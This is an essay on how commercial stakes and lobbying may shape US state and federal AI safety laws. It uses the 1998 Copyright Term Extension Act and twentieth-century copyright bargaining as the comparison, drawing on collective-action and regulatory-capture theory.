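# Predicting how commercial stakes in AI will shape safety law, from the history of intellectual property

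## What AI safety laws require and who has money at stake

AI safety laws require companies to find, disclose or reduce the risk that an AI system will cause serious harm. In the United States these laws are recent, and states have passed most of them. California enacted one in September 2025, New York followed, and Illinois became the third state to do so on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union has its own, broader AI Act. The companies that must obey these laws have a lot of money at stake in the wording, and they lobby over it. For more than a century, the industries with the most at stake in copyright and patent law likewise helped write and rewrite the statutes. That history offers one way to forecast which parts of AI safety law will last.

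The two groups of companies that matter most are frontier developers and deployers. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Deployers use AI systems in their products or decisions without having trained the models, as a bank does when it offers its customers a chatbot. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, singled out California's law because it placed duties on developers, whereas the more familiar type of law places them on deployers.

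### The main provisions

A safety law is made up of separate provisions, and a legislature can keep one while dropping another. Coverage thresholds determine which firms have any duties under the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same revenue threshold. Companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* estimates that the law covers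 a handful of companies in practice.

SB 53's central duty is that a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it tests its models for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and it must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escaping control. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover but sets no safety standard for any of them. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. It may redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

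Incident reporting rules require developers to tell a public authority when something goes wrong. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Filling in the report costs little. A firm has more reason to fear creating a written admission. SB 53 reduces that risk by exempting the reports from the state's public records law, although officials may still pass them to the legislature or to federal agencies.

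In a third-party audit, an outside body checks the developer's practices. Illinois requires one every year from January 2028, with rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks the company only against its own published standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. An audit can therefore show that a company has failed to meet its standards, but not that those standards are too weak. Companies disagree about audit rules. When California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may carry out such audits, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to a California-specific regime, while OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

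SB 53 protects whistleblowers by forbidding a developer to punish staff responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. An employee who sues need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report.

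A release ban is more intrusive than any of these. California's 2024 bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have forbidden developers to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 has no such ban, and a developer may release a model on the day it publishes the required transparency report.

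Liability means having to pay for harm. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue a developer whose breach of the act caused death, injury or property damage. SB 53 leaves existing rights to sue unchanged, and Illinois gives injured people no new right to sue. A developer can be fined for a breach even if it harmed no one. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

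Duties on deployers come from a different group of laws, which deal more with everyday decisions than with catastrophe. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required businesses that used AI in decisions such as hiring or lending to assess the system for discrimination. Frontier laws have tended to impose no duties on deployers. A draft federal bill of June 2026 imposes none either, but the law firm Taft Stettinius & Hollister expects developers to pass some of the burden on to deployers through contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

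| Provision | Main cost to a firm | Who pays directly | Who else stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | Every duty below, for a firm over the line | Frontier developers | Investors in growing developers |
| Published safety framework | Compliance work; some disclosed secrets | Frontier developers | Hardly anyone |
| Incident reporting | Compliance work; evidence for later lawsuits | Frontier developers | Investors, if bad news gets out |
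| Third-party audit | Fees; outsiders' access to secrets | Frontier developers | Deployers, through contract terms |
| Whistleblower protection | Employee lawsuits; disclosed secrets | Frontier developers | Investors, if bad news gets out |
| Release ban | Delayed or lost sales | Frontier developers | Investors; chip, cloud and data-centre companies; deployers |
| Liability | Lawsuits, with damages that may have no ceiling | Frontier developers, sometimes deployers | Investors; insurers |
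| Fines | A capped payment | Frontier developers | Hardly anyone |
| Deployer duties | Compliance work; lawsuits; slower adoption | Deployers | Frontier developers, through lost customers |

### The size of the stakes

OpenAI has more reason to worry about a delayed product than about a fine. It told investors that its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for a violation, about every 13 minutes. But its growth is not assured. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that annualized revenue was unchanged from two months earlier and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections.

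Anthropic's accounts are public because the company sold shares in November 2026. Its filing showed $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of the year, about 13.5 times the figure for the same period in 2025, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Investors then paid more than $81.3 billion for the new shares, a record, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That price makes sense only if sales keep growing fast for years, so the shareholders' money depends on models Anthropic has not yet released.

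These laws require almost nothing of chip makers, cloud companies and data-centre owners, but those companies have as much money at stake in some of the provisions as the developers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that pace, so Anthropic can pay its suppliers in full only if it grows much more. Cloud companies also have a stake in Anthropic's sales, because nearly half of its revenue passes through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run.

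These sums make some provisions look cheap and others very expensive. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic is an interested party, and the legislature found in SB 53 that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, so a company that discloses less would have more to do. Still, for the largest developers, the extra cost of publishing a framework is probably negligible.

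A delayed release could cost a developer far more than a fine. Suppose a release ban held back a new Anthropic model for one month, and a tenth of that month's revenue depended on the model. At its third-quarter revenue pace, the company would lose about $560 million, or 560 times California's maximum fine. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because customers might keep using the older model, and a ban that delayed every developer equally would cost each of them less than one that let a rival release first. But even a loss one-tenth as large would be 56 times the maximum fine.

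The AI industry's political spending suggests that it sees large stakes. AI companies and their backers put hundreds of millions of dollars into the 2026 US midterm elections, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). Much of it went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates. Anthropic was a partial exception, since its reported $20 million was restricted to educating the public about AI policy. The other donors mainly wanted a single national framework in place of separate state laws.

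The legal means to that end is preemption, the displacement of state law by a federal law on the same subject. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state one, and Congress can also expressly reserve a whole field for itself. The June 2026 draft would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Federal law can override SB 53 in this way, and SB 53 in turn overrides any city or county rule on catastrophic risk from frontier models. If the federal duty is as strict as the state duties it replaces, companies save the cost of complying with several regimes and the public loses little. But Congress can eliminate every provision in the table in one vote if it displaces the state laws without replacing them.

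### Six forms of weakening

A change weakens a provision if it makes the provision less demanding on firms. Such changes can take six forms, and the history of SB 53 includes an example of each. Most of these examples appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill from shortly before it passed.

- Scope is the range of firms, models or people that a provision reaches. Legislators raised the revenue line for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
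- The trigger is the event that sets a duty in motion. Certain kinds of incident came to count only if they had actually caused harm.
- The duty is what the firm must do. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and instead owed the state a confidential summary.
- The penalty is the price of a breach. The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million.
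- The start date is when the duty begins. An earlier version of the bill, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, put off annual audits until 2030. (The final bill had no audits at all.)
- Enforcement covers who may act on the law and with what powers. The Attorney General lost a proposed power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

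An amendment that weakens a bill in this sense can make it better or worse, so each amendment has to be judged separately, even within the same bill. The committee chose the 2030 date because few AI auditors existed and the trade needed time to grow. An immediate duty might well have produced audits that nobody could trust. Legislators also exempted false statements about risk that a company had made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That exemption makes misleading statements harder to punish, but it may also make engineers more willing to put an honest guess in writing. The tenfold cut in the maximum fine is harder to defend on such grounds, given what the covered companies earn.

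### Why copyright and patents serve as the comparison

Copyright gives the maker of a book, song, film or computer program the exclusive right to copy, sell, perform and adapt it. The right begins as soon as the work is written down or otherwise recorded, and in the United States it now generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make, use and sell a new and non-obvious invention, usually for 20 years from the date of application. The inventor must apply for it, satisfy an examiner and publish how the invention works. Both are forms of intellectual property. Under each, the public accepts higher prices and less freedom to copy for a limited time in exchange for more works and inventions.

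Congress passed its first copyright and patent acts in 1790 and has had to revisit the law whenever a new technology disrupted it. Player pianos, radio, cable television, the video recorder and the internet each set established companies against newcomers, and both sides took their case to Congress. Records of the hearings, drafts and votes survive, so historians can often trace a clause to the industry that asked for it and see what happened over the following decades. AI safety law is far too new to study this way. The oldest U.S. statute on frontier AI dates from 2025, and Illinois will not require its first audit until 2028.

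The comparison is imperfect because film studios and record companies mostly asked legislators for rights against the public, whereas AI developers mostly ask for relief from duties towards it. But the stakes are distributed similarly, with large gains for a few companies and harms spread across the public. A longer copyright may be worth a fortune to one studio and cost each viewer a few cents. A weaker audit rule may save a developer significant expense while adding a risk to everyone else that no one person has much reason to fight.

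## Why a few firms can outweigh a large public: the 1998 copyright extension

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people who share an interest often fail to defend it. Many political thinkers had assumed that a group will organise whenever all its members would gain from doing so. Olson pointed out that a person who contributes to a shared campaign bears the full cost of the contribution but receives only a small part of the benefit. He also receives that part if he stays at home and the others win without him. In simplified form, a self-interested member contributes only if

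p × g > c

where g is what he personally gains if the campaign succeeds, p is the amount by which his own contribution raises the chance of success, and c is what the contribution costs him. In a small group, p and g can both be large. In a group of millions, both are usually tiny.

Suppose a bill would transfer $330 million a year from 100 million households to five firms of equal size. Households would lose another $70 million a year in value because some people would stop buying at the higher price. The public would lose more than the firms gain, but each household would lose only $4 a year, while each firm would gain $66 million. If a lobbying campaign costs $5 million and raises the bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, it increases each firm's expected gain by $13.2 million in the first year alone. A firm would therefore pay for the whole campaign even if the other four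 contributed nothing.

A household might spend an hour reading about the bill and writing to Congress to oppose it. If that hour is worth $20, it is worth more than the $4 the household could save in the first year, even if the letter were certain to defeat the bill. If the letter has a one-in-a-million chance of defeating it, the expected saving over twenty years is less than a hundredth of a cent. Households could outspend the firm two to one if each gave ten cents, but each would do better by keeping its ten cents and letting the others pay.

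Olson allowed that large groups do organise when someone can force members to pay, as a union with compulsory dues can, or offer them a benefit that non-members do not get, such as insurance. He called such a benefit a selective incentive. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalled that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", which is false if taken literally. People write to legislators and give to causes for no private gain, and Ostrom studied many communities that managed shared land and water successfully. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that large groups spend far less on defending their interests than those interests are worth.

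### What politicians get in return

Olson's argument predicts who will lobby. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, considered what lobbyists can offer. The state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, so every industry has something to gain or fear from it. Stigler argued that industries get favourable regulation from politicians in exchange for votes and money. The law professor Cary Coglianese has listed some of the things industries provide, including campaign contributions, fund-raising, jobs for party members and contracts with politicians' own law firms. An unorganised public cannot offer these things, and it cannot easily punish a politician who ignores it.

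Stigler also argued that an industry prefers benefits that newcomers cannot share. He asked why the American oil industry, powerful as it was, had obtained limits on imports rather than cash from the Treasury. His answer was that new firms would have entered the business to collect a share of the cash, whereas an import quota could be reserved for existing firms.

Even a powerful industry rarely gets everything it wants. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, explained why in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). He imagined a politician who sets a price and wants support from both the seller and the buyers. Suppose a book costs nothing to print, 100 people would take a free copy, and one of them drops out for every dollar added to the price. The publisher earns most at $50, when 50 people buy and revenue is $2,500. If the politician lowers the price to $45, revenue falls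 only to $2,475, a loss of 1%. But the buyers' total benefit, meaning what the book is worth to them minus what they pay, rises by about 21%. Because a small cut helps buyers a lot and takes almost nothing from the publisher, the politician has a reason to set the price below the one the publisher would choose. How far below depends on how well each side can reward or punish him.

In Peltzman's example the seller is organised and the buyers are not, but a policy's costs can be as concentrated as its benefits. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether a few people or many receive the benefits, and whether a few or many bear the costs.

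| | A few bear the costs | Many bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| A few receive the benefits | Interest-group politics: two organised sides bargain | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually get their way |
| Many receive the benefits | Entrepreneurial politics: a champion has to rouse the public | Majoritarian politics: general opinion decides |

In Wilson's grid, passing a safety law is entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers bear the costs and the public benefits. A legislator or campaigner has to win the public's attention, often with the help of a scandal or an accident. Removing a duty from the same law a few years later is client politics, because the developers benefit and the public bears the risk. The law's supporters have to hold the public's attention for as long as they want the law to last, because the developers can get the duty removed during a single lapse.

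Pepper Culpepper, also a political scientist, made public attention central to the theory. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compared the politics of corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while few voters cared. Politicians deferred to managers' expertise, and business representatives sat on the informal groups that worked out the details. When salience rose, meaning that voters noticed an issue and cared about it, politicians had more to lose by siding with business. Wilson's categories are therefore less fixed than they look, because a policy with the same winners and losers can turn out differently once voters start paying attention.

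### How the extension passed

The US Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998 looks like a nearly pure case of client politics. It added 20 years to every existing and future copyright. For new works by individual authors, the term rose from the author's life plus 50 years to life plus 70. For works made for hire, which include most Hollywood films, it rose from 75 years after publication to 95, or 120 years after creation if that came sooner. The term for works from before 1978 also rose to 95 years. Without the Act, works from the 1920s would soon have entered the public domain, where anyone may copy them.

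*Copyright Term Extension and Music Licensing* (Schrader, 1998), a Congressional Research Service report, recorded the supporters' two main arguments. The first was that people now lived longer, so life plus 50 years no longer provided for an author's heirs as well as it once had. The second was that the European Union had adopted a term of life plus 70 years. Under the international "rule of the shorter term", European countries could stop protecting an American work when its American copyright ended. American owners would then lose 20 years of European income that European owners kept.

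Both chambers passed the final bill on October 7, 1998. The Senate used unanimous consent, under which a bill passes if no senator objects. According to the Senate pages of the Congressional Record (1998), one senator's question held the bill up briefly, but nobody objected when the majority leader, Trent Lott, asked again. The House passed it by voice vote, which leaves no record of how any member voted. House leaders had brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, which allows only 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments. Both members who controlled the debate time supported the bill.

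No speaker in the debate recorded in *Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act* (Congressional Record, 1998) argued against longer copyrights. The act was named after Sonny Bono, a songwriter and congressman who had sponsored an earlier version and had recently died. His widow and successor, Mary Bono, told the House that he had wanted copyright to last forever. Her staff had advised her that this would violate the Constitution, which allows copyright only for "limited Times", so she suggested that the committee consider a proposal by Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, to make the term forever less one day.

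A voice vote is weak evidence of lobbying, since Congress also passes many harmless bills that way. The contrast with the recorded votes is more telling, because members had to take a public position only where organised groups stood on both sides. The chronology of the bill in Manz's *Federal Copyright Law* (1999) lists only two recorded votes, both from March 1998, when the House first passed its own version. Both concerned whether restaurants should pay for the music they played. The House voted 150 to 259 on one amendment and 297 to 112 on the other.

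### The price of the restaurants' consent

Under US law, a bar that plays the radio to its customers performs the music in public and may need a licence. Songwriters and music publishers collect the licence fees through performing rights societies, chiefly the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) and Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI). The National Restaurant Association and its allies in Congress had sought relief from these fees for years. They refused to let the copyright extension pass without that relief, arguing that if copyright owners got 20 more years, users of music should get something too. The owners denied that the two issues were related.

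The restaurants won an exemption for radio and television music in places smaller than 3,750 square feet, and shops won the same exemption below 2,000 square feet. Larger premises could qualify if they used no more than six loudspeakers and, for television, no more than four sets with screens of up to 55 inches. Small proprietors also gained the right to challenge fees in regional courts instead of only in New York. In return, the restaurants' side dropped its demands for binding arbitration over fees and for an end to landlords' liability for music played by their tenants. Lott said the groups involved had "all given more than they wanted to".

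This exemption was a side payment, a benefit written into a law to buy off an organised opponent. Representative Jerrold Nadler, who supported the longer term, objected that the average restaurant paid only $400 a year in licence fees, a trivial expense for the restaurant, while such fees made up a large share of some songwriters' income. By Olson's reasoning, $400 was too little for any one owner to fight hard over, but restaurants already had a national association with staff and allies in Congress, so no owner had to start a campaign. The administration warned that the exemption would breach trade treaties, and a World Trade Organization panel later agreed that the part covering bars, restaurants and shops did.

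Other groups got less. Libraries and archives complained that the public domain would shrink, and Congress let them copy a work for preservation or research in the last 20 years of its term, if its owner was not selling it and no copy was available at a reasonable price. Screenwriters, directors and actors wanted a share of the extra film income, but the Act included only a nonbinding statement that studios should negotiate with them in good faith. A separate law that month helped them collect payments already due under their contracts when a studio sold its film rights. The industry had to give something up, as Peltzman predicted, but the concessions went to groups with lobbyists, and people who simply bought books and records got nothing.

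### Songwriters, Disney and the coalition

Most popular accounts credit the Act to the Walt Disney Company. Within weeks of its passage, Eagle Forum (1998), a conservative advocacy group, called Disney the bill's chief promoter and noted that the copyright on Mickey Mouse would otherwise have expired in 2003, followed by those on Pluto, Goofy and Donald Duck. *The Mouse That Ate the Public Domain* (Sprigman, 2002) begins the story with Disney's representatives arriving in Washington to ask for help. The online magazine ProMarket reported that Disney had donated to 19 of the bill's co-sponsors, including nine of its twelve Senate sponsors.

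The legal historian Zvi Rosen has shown that this account is badly exaggerated. *Who Framed Mickey Mouse?* (Rosen, 2024) found that Disney wanted the extension and lobbied for it, but that songwriters' heirs and their advocates led a broad coalition. The order of events supports him. Rosen's *The Steamboat Willie Smokescreen* reports that songwriters and their families began pressing for the extension through ASCAP in 1993, when Europe lengthened its own term. By 1995 Congress had received supportive testimony or letters from Bob Dylan, Quincy Jones, Don Henley and Stephen Sondheim. Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, met Lott in early 1998, when the campaign was about five years old. Donations do not settle how much influence Disney had, because companies often give to politicians who already agree with them.

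Rosen takes a side in copyright politics himself, arguing that the story about Disney distracts people from technology companies that profit from creators' work without paying enough for it. But he concedes that Disney's lobbying "surely helped", and the text of the Act fits his account. The Act gave some authors' heirs a new chance to cancel old contracts and take back the rights for the added 20 years. A studio or a music publisher would hardly have asked for that, since the heirs would be reclaiming rights from companies like it.

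The correction matters for the theory because songwriters and their heirs do not resemble the five large firms in the example. There are thousands of them, and most earn modest sums. Olson's idea of a selective incentive explains how they could act together anyway. A songwriter joins ASCAP to get paid when businesses play his songs, and the society can then use the organisation its members already support to lobby for longer copyrights. The public had no comparable organisation. According to Nova Southeastern University's copyright blog, which also rejects the Disney story, Dennis Karjala, a law professor in Arizona, became the opposition's de facto leader. A forecast that counts only large companies will overlook smaller beneficiaries who already pay dues to a working association.

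### What 20 more years were worth

In 2002, seventeen economists told the Supreme Court that the extension made little economic sense. They included Milton Friedman, Kenneth Arrow and Ronald Coase, who disagreed about much else. Their brief, *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002), examined how much the longer term would encourage people to create new works. An author deciding whether to write a book considers what future royalties are worth today. At an interest rate of 7%, a dollar due in n years is worth 1/1.07ⁿ dollars now, because that sum would grow to a dollar by then.

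Take an author who writes a book and lives for another 30 years. Under the old law the copyright lasted 80 years (30 plus 50), and under the new one it lasts 100. If the book earns $1 every year, the calculation is as follows:

- Years 1 to 80 are worth (1 − 1.07⁻⁸⁰)/0.07, or $14.22.
- Years 81 to 100 are worth (1.07⁻⁸⁰ − 1.07⁻¹⁰⁰)/0.07, or $0.047.
- The increase is 0.047/14.22, or about 0.33%.

At a 7% interest rate, the old term was worth about $142,200 on the day the author finished a book that earns $10,000 a year, and the extension added about $470, or 0.33%. Akerlof and colleagues put the increase at 1.28% if the rate is 5%, and at 0.04% if it is 10%. These figures are probably too high, because they are calculated as if a book sold as well in its hundredth year as in its first. Making copyright perpetual would have added at most another 0.12% at the 7% rate, so writers of new books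 already had nearly all the encouragement that a longer term could give them.

The extension was worth far more to the owner of an old work. Suppose a song still earned $10,000 a year and its copyright was about to expire, so that the copyright was worth almost nothing to its owner. The extension gave the owner 20 more years of income starting immediately, worth about $106,000 at the same 7% rate. That is roughly 224 times what the new author gained from an extension of the same length, because the new author has to wait 80 years for it. The extra income could not encourage anyone to write the song, which already existed. Stigler expected industries to seek this kind of benefit, since newcomers cannot add to the supply of hits from 1925.

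Copyright owners had arguments for the extension. Rappaport (1998), in *Copyright Term Extension*, a Congressional Research Service study, accepted that old films need continual preservation and that an owner may invest more in this than anyone would if the film were free to copy. The seventeen economists replied that few works still earn enough after 75 years for this to matter, and that a new translation or a brand name has its own legal protection. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, objected that the economists' brief omitted some relevant considerations and that data contradicted some of its assumptions. For example, a small rise in expected income might be enough to make a marginal book worth writing. That argument can apply only to future works, and most of the money at stake in the following decades came from existing ones.

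The European argument is stronger because it applies to old works too. American owners stood to collect 20 more years of income from foreign listeners and readers, which would benefit the United States even if it encouraged no new work. This explains the longer term for songwriters well, but it does much less to explain why the term for companies rose from 75 years to 95, since the European directive gave most company-owned works only 70. (Films were less clear, because Europe counted their term from the deaths of the director and other contributors, and nobody was sure how this would apply to American studios.) Congress therefore gave corporate owners more than it needed to match Europe, so lobbying better explains that part of the Act.

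Rappaport estimated what the extension would cost the public. By 2017, the books, songs and films that would otherwise have lost protection would be earning their owners about $330 million a year in 1997 prices. If the copyrights expired, competition between publishers would pass that money to consumers as lower prices. Spread over 100 million households, the cost is $3.30 per household a year, up from about 50 cents in 2002. These figures leave out the losses to people who would have bought at the lower price, and to documentary makers and others who would have reused old material without having to trace its owners.

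Congress could have reduced the extension's harm to the public by charging owners a fee for the extra 20 years, an idea that interested some members. Owners of valuable works would have paid it, and everything else would have entered the public domain on time. Most old works earn nothing. Rappaport found that only about 12% of the books whose owners had renewed their copyrights decades earlier were still in print, and owners of most books had never renewed at all. As of May 1998, nobody had introduced a bill for such a fee in that Congress. In Peltzman's terms, the fee was a chance to help the public at little cost to the industry, but no organised group had a strong reason to insist on it.

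### The challenge in court

Opponents organised more effectively after the Act had passed. Eric Eldred, who published out-of-copyright books online, challenged it in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* with the help of the law professor Lawrence Lessig. The American Association of Law Libraries (2002) and other library, archive and history groups joined a brief on Eldred's side, although Congress had written an exemption for libraries into the Act. Eldred's supporters adopted the slogan "Free the Mouse", which relied on the exaggerated account of Disney's role but linked an obscure subject to a character people recognised.

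The Supreme Court upheld the Act in January 2003 by seven votes to two. The majority held that a term of life plus 70 years was still a limited time, and that Congress, not the Court, should judge whether a longer term was good policy. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent used arithmetic much like the economists'. After the decision, the public's side could seek change only through Congress, where it had lost in 1998 without a recorded vote. It did better later, and Congress had passed no further extension by 2019, when works from 1923 entered the public domain.

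### What the case predicts for AI safety law

The 1998 Act suggests that the easiest safety provisions to weaken are those that cost only a few firms money and that few voters have heard of. The firms have a strong reason to ask for relief, and the people who would lose protection are unlikely to notice. Two examples are the definition of a reportable incident, which could be narrowed, and the revenue threshold, where raising one number can release a company from most of a law's duties. Removing a ban on releasing dangerous models would be harder to do quietly, because anyone can understand what such a ban is for.

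The restaurants' success suggests a second prediction. If weakening a provision would hurt an organised group, legislators will probably offer that group a concession before they abandon the change. For example, auditors who expect to earn fees from mandatory audits might accept a later start date in exchange for a guaranteed role. Such a bargain could leave the public less safe even if it satisfied every group negotiating it.

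These predictions are less certain because a serious accident involving an AI system could make millions of voters care about safety law within a day. No single event was likely to do that for copyright terms, and nobody's life depends on when a song enters the public domain. AI developers can therefore rely less on public inattention than copyright owners could. The 1998 Act is also a single case in which lobbying succeeded, so we cannot tell from it how often similar lobbying fails. Statistical studies are better suited to that question.

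In *Regulating AI* (2025), Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, applied Olson's theory to a technology whose dangers become clear only as people use it. Regulators need time to learn which rules are worth having, but the industry grows while they learn and may become strong enough to stop them from acting. In his account, an industry's political power depends on its market size but also on how many voters work in it or supply it, where they live, and whether the public likes its message. He recommended giving a chosen agency clear authority early, and keeping the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with the most jobs, so that they do not lobby together.

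Competition between AI companies could also divide them politically. Callander saw this as the best outcome for regulators because rival firms would have reasons to reveal what they know. The split between OpenAI and the Business Software Alliance over California's audit laws is an early sign of this. The copyright owners of 1998 were not divided over the longer copyright term itself. An audit rule that some large developers want to keep should therefore be harder to weaken than a reporting rule that all of them want to relax.

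## How copyright statutes were written by the industries they governed

The restaurants' bargain of 1998 followed an old routine. For most of the twentieth century, Congress let the businesses that depended on copyright negotiate the wording of copyright statutes among themselves. In *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (1989), the law professor Jessica Litman reconstructed the process from records of the meetings and hearings. The Copyright Office or a congressional committee would urge the affected industries to meet, they would bargain, and Congress would enact what they agreed on. When they could not agree, the bill stalled.

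In Stigler's theory, politicians weigh what each lobby offers and then choose, but the legislators in Litman's account left the substance of a bill to the industries, provided they produced a text they could all endorse. The legislators' usual excuse was that copyright was too technical. In a House debate in 1932, one member said that nobody could write such a bill on the floor, and another replied that nobody could write it in committee either. Litman was unconvinced, because Congress wrote tax law, which is at least as complicated. The difference was that Congress had never given copyright comparable staff.

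### Player pianos and the Act of 1909

In 1905 the Librarian of Congress invited authors, publishers, composers, libraries, printers' unions and others to a series of meetings on a new copyright law. Senators had told him that Congress could not properly authorise such a conference but would welcome one if he called it himself. Most of those he invited already benefited from the existing law. The National Educational Association attended some of the sessions on the public's behalf but took no active part.

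The makers of piano rolls and phonographs were not invited to the conference that produced the copyright bill. A piano roll is a strip of perforated paper that makes a player piano play a tune, and courts had held that making one did not infringe the copyright in the music. The bill would have reversed this by giving copyright owners control over any device that reproduced their music in sound. The roll and phonograph companies called the procedure a scandal, and the congressional committees split over four versions of the clause. At the end of the 1908 hearings, a songwriters' representative suggested that the two sides meet. The chairman of the House committee promised that the bill would pass if they agreed.

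They settled on a compulsory licence, under which the owner cannot refuse permission and the law fixes the price. Once a copyright owner had allowed one recording of a song, any other company could make its own for two cents per roll or record. The bill also exempted music played on coin-operated machines. These machines stood mainly in penny arcades, and people thought they helped sell sheet music. Congress passed the bill within the month.

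Film companies had not bothered to attend the hearings. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that a film of the novel *Ben Hur* infringed the book's copyright, and the industry asked Congress for relief. A committee member told the film companies to bargain with the live theatre producers who opposed them. Novelists took no part in the talks, and the amendment that followed in 1912 sharply reduced what a film company owed for infringing a novel, but not what it owed for infringing a play.

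A strong enough group outside the negotiations could still defeat a bill. Broadcasters walked out of a conference in the 1920s after a quarrel with ASCAP, the songwriters' and publishers' society, and then helped block the bill that the others had agreed on. Two decades of talks produced no general revision before the Second World War ended the effort. Meanwhile, judges had to decide, under a law written before radio existed, whether a song broadcast to people in separate homes was a public performance.

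### Twenty-one years of bargaining

Arthur Fisher, who headed the Copyright Office in the 1950s, wanted his staff to settle copyright policy by studying the issues and consulting experts, instead of leaving it to industry lobbyists as before. The resulting report came out in 1961, after his death, and some copyright lawyers disliked it so much that they said they would rather keep the 1909 Act. His successor, Abraham Kaminstein, dropped the unpopular proposals and brought the industries back into the negotiations. Congress passed the new Copyright Act in 1976, 21 years after the revision began.

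*Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History* (Litman, 1987) shows that members of Congress in those years mediated, set terms and threatened people who would not negotiate. The dispute over jukeboxes is an example. Phonograph manufacturers had used the exemption for penny arcades to build a jukebox industry that paid songwriters nothing for playing their music. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, suggested making jukebox operators fully liable if they refused to bargain, and the committee sent its lawyer to Chicago to look for a compromise. In April 1967, when the House was already debating the bill, Celler called the two sides into a meeting and demanded a settlement.

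The parties agreed on a flat payment of $8 a year for each jukebox, or about two cents a day for all the copyrighted music it played. According to Litman, no member of the subcommittee would have designed such a deal. The members supported it because the parties accepted it.

### Broad rights and narrow exemptions

The industries in these talks found a formula that nearly all of them could support. Copyright owners received broad rights, meant to cover uses not yet invented. Each group of users in the talks received an exemption that closely fit its own business, but nobody drafted the exemptions to cover future uses. The Copyright Office defended the broad rights in 1965 by pointing to the jukebox, a use of music that had looked trivial in 1909 and had later become valuable.

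The rules for charity concerts show how closely the exemptions depended on who took part in the negotiations. The 1965 bill allowed charities to hold concerts without a music licence as long as they paid no performers, promoters or organisers. Agricultural fairs then lobbied for an exemption and got one that at first applied even if the performers were paid. Veterans' and fraternal organisations mostly stayed out of the discussion, and when the Act took effect, they found they needed licences for benefit events with hired bands. They went to Congress and received their own exemption in 1982.

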